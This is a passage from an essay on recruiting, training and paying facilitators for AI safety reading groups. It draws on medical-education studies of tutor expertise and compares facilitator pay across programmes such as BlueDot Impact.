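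Teaching skill may not make up for a wider gap in knowledge. *The Impact of Tutor Expertise on the Students' Scores* (Mlika, Zorgati and Mezni, 2022) describes a 2001 trial by Hay and Katsikitis with 118 fourth-year medical students. One tutor was a practising psychiatrist and the other a psychologist with no clinical training in the area. The psychiatrist's students did better on the final test, although Peets and colleagues report that the psychologist had higher ratings for teaching. The trial had only one tutor of each kind, so the result may reflect those two individuals. It still gives organisers a reason not to judge facilitators mainly by participants' ratings.

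The evidence from larger reviews is less clear than their size suggests. *Exploring the Relationships Between Tutor Background, Tutor Training, and Student Learning* (Leary, Walker and colleagues, 2013) combined 94 studies comparing problem-based learning with traditional teaching. Students gained about as much with novice tutors as with experts. But "expert" meant having at least one more degree than the students, a much lower standard than BlueDot's, so a new doctoral student teaching undergraduates would count.

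Mlika and colleagues found a slight advantage for non-experts but did not consider it conclusive. Their definitions of an expert varied even more, with lenient tutors counted as the experts in one study and empathetic tutors in another. *Does your group matter?*, a 2022 review, reports that most studies found no significant difference in learning. Non-experts were better liked for managing the group, and experts for steering discussion towards the aims of the case.

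The reviews contain little evidence about tutor training. Leary and colleagues collected 223 results, but only 104 included information on whether tutors were trained, and only three of those were for untrained tutors. Those three showed no gain over traditional teaching, but they varied so widely that the difference between trained and untrained tutors was not statistically significant. Leary and colleagues still take the lack of gain as support for training.

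*Enhancing peer teaching and psychological outcomes in medical education* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested training more directly, in a randomised trial in China with 122 final-year medical students who taught small groups of first-years. Half the tutors attended a two-hour workshop. Over the next 12 weeks, staff watched these tutors teach and gave them feedback, and the tutors wrote in a journal after each of their six sessions. The other half used the same session plans and materials without this help.

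First-years whose tutors had the extra support averaged 7.9 out of 10 on a knowledge test, compared with 5.3 for the rest. This is a very large difference for so little training, and the figures look odd. If the reported spread of 0.31 points describes individual scores, about nine in ten of the 411 students with supported tutors must have scored exactly 8. The spread may instead describe the averages for each tutor's group. The trial also can't separate the effect of the workshop from that of the feedback that followed it.

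AI safety organisers could copy the observation and feedback. However, one of the main themes in these tutors' journals was uncertainty about whether their content was accurate, even though they were finishing a medical degree, had taught before and were teaching beginners. Two hours of training in how to teach would not have removed that uncertainty.

Students notice this uncertainty too. In *Peer-led small groups* (Moore, 2017), randomly chosen second-year students at McGill University led two sessions for their classmates, with no training in teaching and no extra material. Classmates liked the freer discussion, but almost all their complaints were about not knowing whether their answers were right. Many found it helpful when a lecturer went over the first case six days later. After the second session, each group got comments on a written report, but some had spent the session perfecting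 it instead of talking. Moore asked students for their opinions but did not test what they had learned.

An AI safety programme could adapt the follow-up lecture at little cost by having each cohort send its unresolved technical questions to one expert, who would answer them all in a short weekly note. The expert could then support ten beginners, as long as someone in each cohort wrote the questions down.

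Confidence in the facilitator may matter more in a voluntary course than in a medical school because participants can leave. In *Brazilian medical students' perceptions of expert versus non-expert facilitators*, 95% of 252 students agreed that subject experts were very good at building knowledge, while 6% said the same of non-experts. These are opinions rather than test results, and other studies found no such preference. But a programme for experienced professionals has reason to worry about such opinions, even if facilitators new to the subject could teach the material adequately.

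### Choosing facilitators

BlueDot Impact looks for public writing on the subject, work at relevant organisations, a record of mentoring or teaching, and a reputation as someone whose opinion others seek. Most of these are better evidence of knowledge than of skill in running a group. An applicant who writes excellent papers, for example, may still answer questions before participants have had time to think.

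In 2024, BlueDot tested this skill directly when it recruited "teaching fellows", facilitators with a larger part-time role. According to BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment*, applicants filled in a short form, then had a 30-minute interview in which they ran a practice session with the interviewers as participants. A student group could run a similar practice session in ten minutes. One interviewer could confidently make a mistake like Ben's to see whether the applicant notices it and how they respond.

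The role also let BlueDot Impact get more from each capable person. *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow* put the work at 15 to 30 hours a week for 16 weeks, depending on how many cohorts the fellow led. BlueDot was considering having fellows mentor new facilitators as well. A programme that cannot find 20 experts may be able to find five who will each lead four groups, but if one of the five falls ill, four groups have no facilitator.

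University groups can look for expertise among graduate students, though most organisers in *AI Safety University Organizing* found them hard to attract. Some suggested that the best way to involve them was to offer them a leading role, such as running a fellowship. Organisers also thought a group should run an intensive coding programme only if an organiser was confident of helping participants fix their code. A group whose facilitators are enthusiastic but inexperienced could similarly choose topics they can handle.

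### What programmes pay

Pay varies from nothing to well over $1,000 for a single group:

| Programme | Pay for one group | Pay for each further group |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, early 2022 | £800, optional | Not listed |
| BlueDot, earlier rates | £1,180, including £240 for training | £940 |
| AI Safety, Ethics and Society, summer 2024 | $1,000 | $500 |
| AI Safety Cape Town, pilot course | Nothing | Nothing |
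| BlueDot, current five-session course | $1,250 | $750 |
| BlueDot, current six-session courses | $1,500 | $900 |

The totals cover different amounts of work. BlueDot's earlier £1,180 paid for three training units, an introductory meeting, eight discussions and four project meetings. BlueDot now pays $250 per session, which it describes as three hours of preparation and two of discussion at $50 an hour. Its current rates do not include a separate payment for training. It also pays $50 for each individual call with an especially promising participant, up to four calls per group.

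AI Safety, Ethics and Society asked for about five hours a week over 14 weeks, so its $1,000 payment would come to about $14 an hour for someone who worked all 70 hours.

AI Safety Cape Town ran its pilot with 18 volunteer facilitators, and 76 participants finished. Hyams reported great feedback on the facilitators in *Paying our teaching assistants for an AISF course* and asked donors for $220 for each of them after the course, or $3,960 in total. The request raised nothing. The proposed payment for the whole course was less than BlueDot now pays a facilitator for one session. The pilot shows that volunteers can run a fairly large course, but it doesn't show how well they prepared.

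### What pay lets organisers require

Organisers can more easily insist on training if they pay facilitators. The 2021 workshop for AGI Safety Fundamentals was optional, and facilitators lost no pay by skipping it. AI Safety Fundamentals later paid £240 for about eight hours of training, or £30 an hour, and treated it as part of the job. Organisers can also require volunteers to attend, but they have less to offer in return and may lose people who are hard to replace.

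It is harder to ensure preparation for each meeting by paying facilitators. AI Safety Fundamentals asked for about five hours a week during the discussion phase and paid £80 per unit, which is £16 an hour. Yet it estimated from previous facilitators' hours that they earned £27 to £40 an hour, which implies only two to three hours of work per unit, including a two-hour discussion. Some facilitators already knew the material or prepared once for several groups, but many seem to have done much less than the advertised three hours of preparation and other work.

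Facilitators on a fixed fee earn the same whether they prepare for three hours or 20 minutes. Organisers who want to be sure that facilitators have prepared can ask for evidence, such as their own short answers to the week's main exercise. This is a reasonable request of someone paid $150 for three hours of preparation, but a volunteer with exams coming up may reasonably refuse.

Pay also affects who applies. EA Cambridge introduced the £800 stipend so that people with relevant expertise could facilitate regardless of their finances, and those who did not need it could donate it. Georgia Tech's organisers consider a stipend a worthwhile way to attract qualified people. Pay can also attract unsuitable applicants, and BlueDot Impact discourages those who see facilitating as "low-effort passive income".

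At BlueDot's current rates, a student group would need $6,000 to pay four facilitators for a six-session course. Paying them $30 an hour for four hours of training would cost $480. A group with committed volunteers and little money could start with the training and spend anything left over on a few hours with an expert who can answer questions the facilitators can't.
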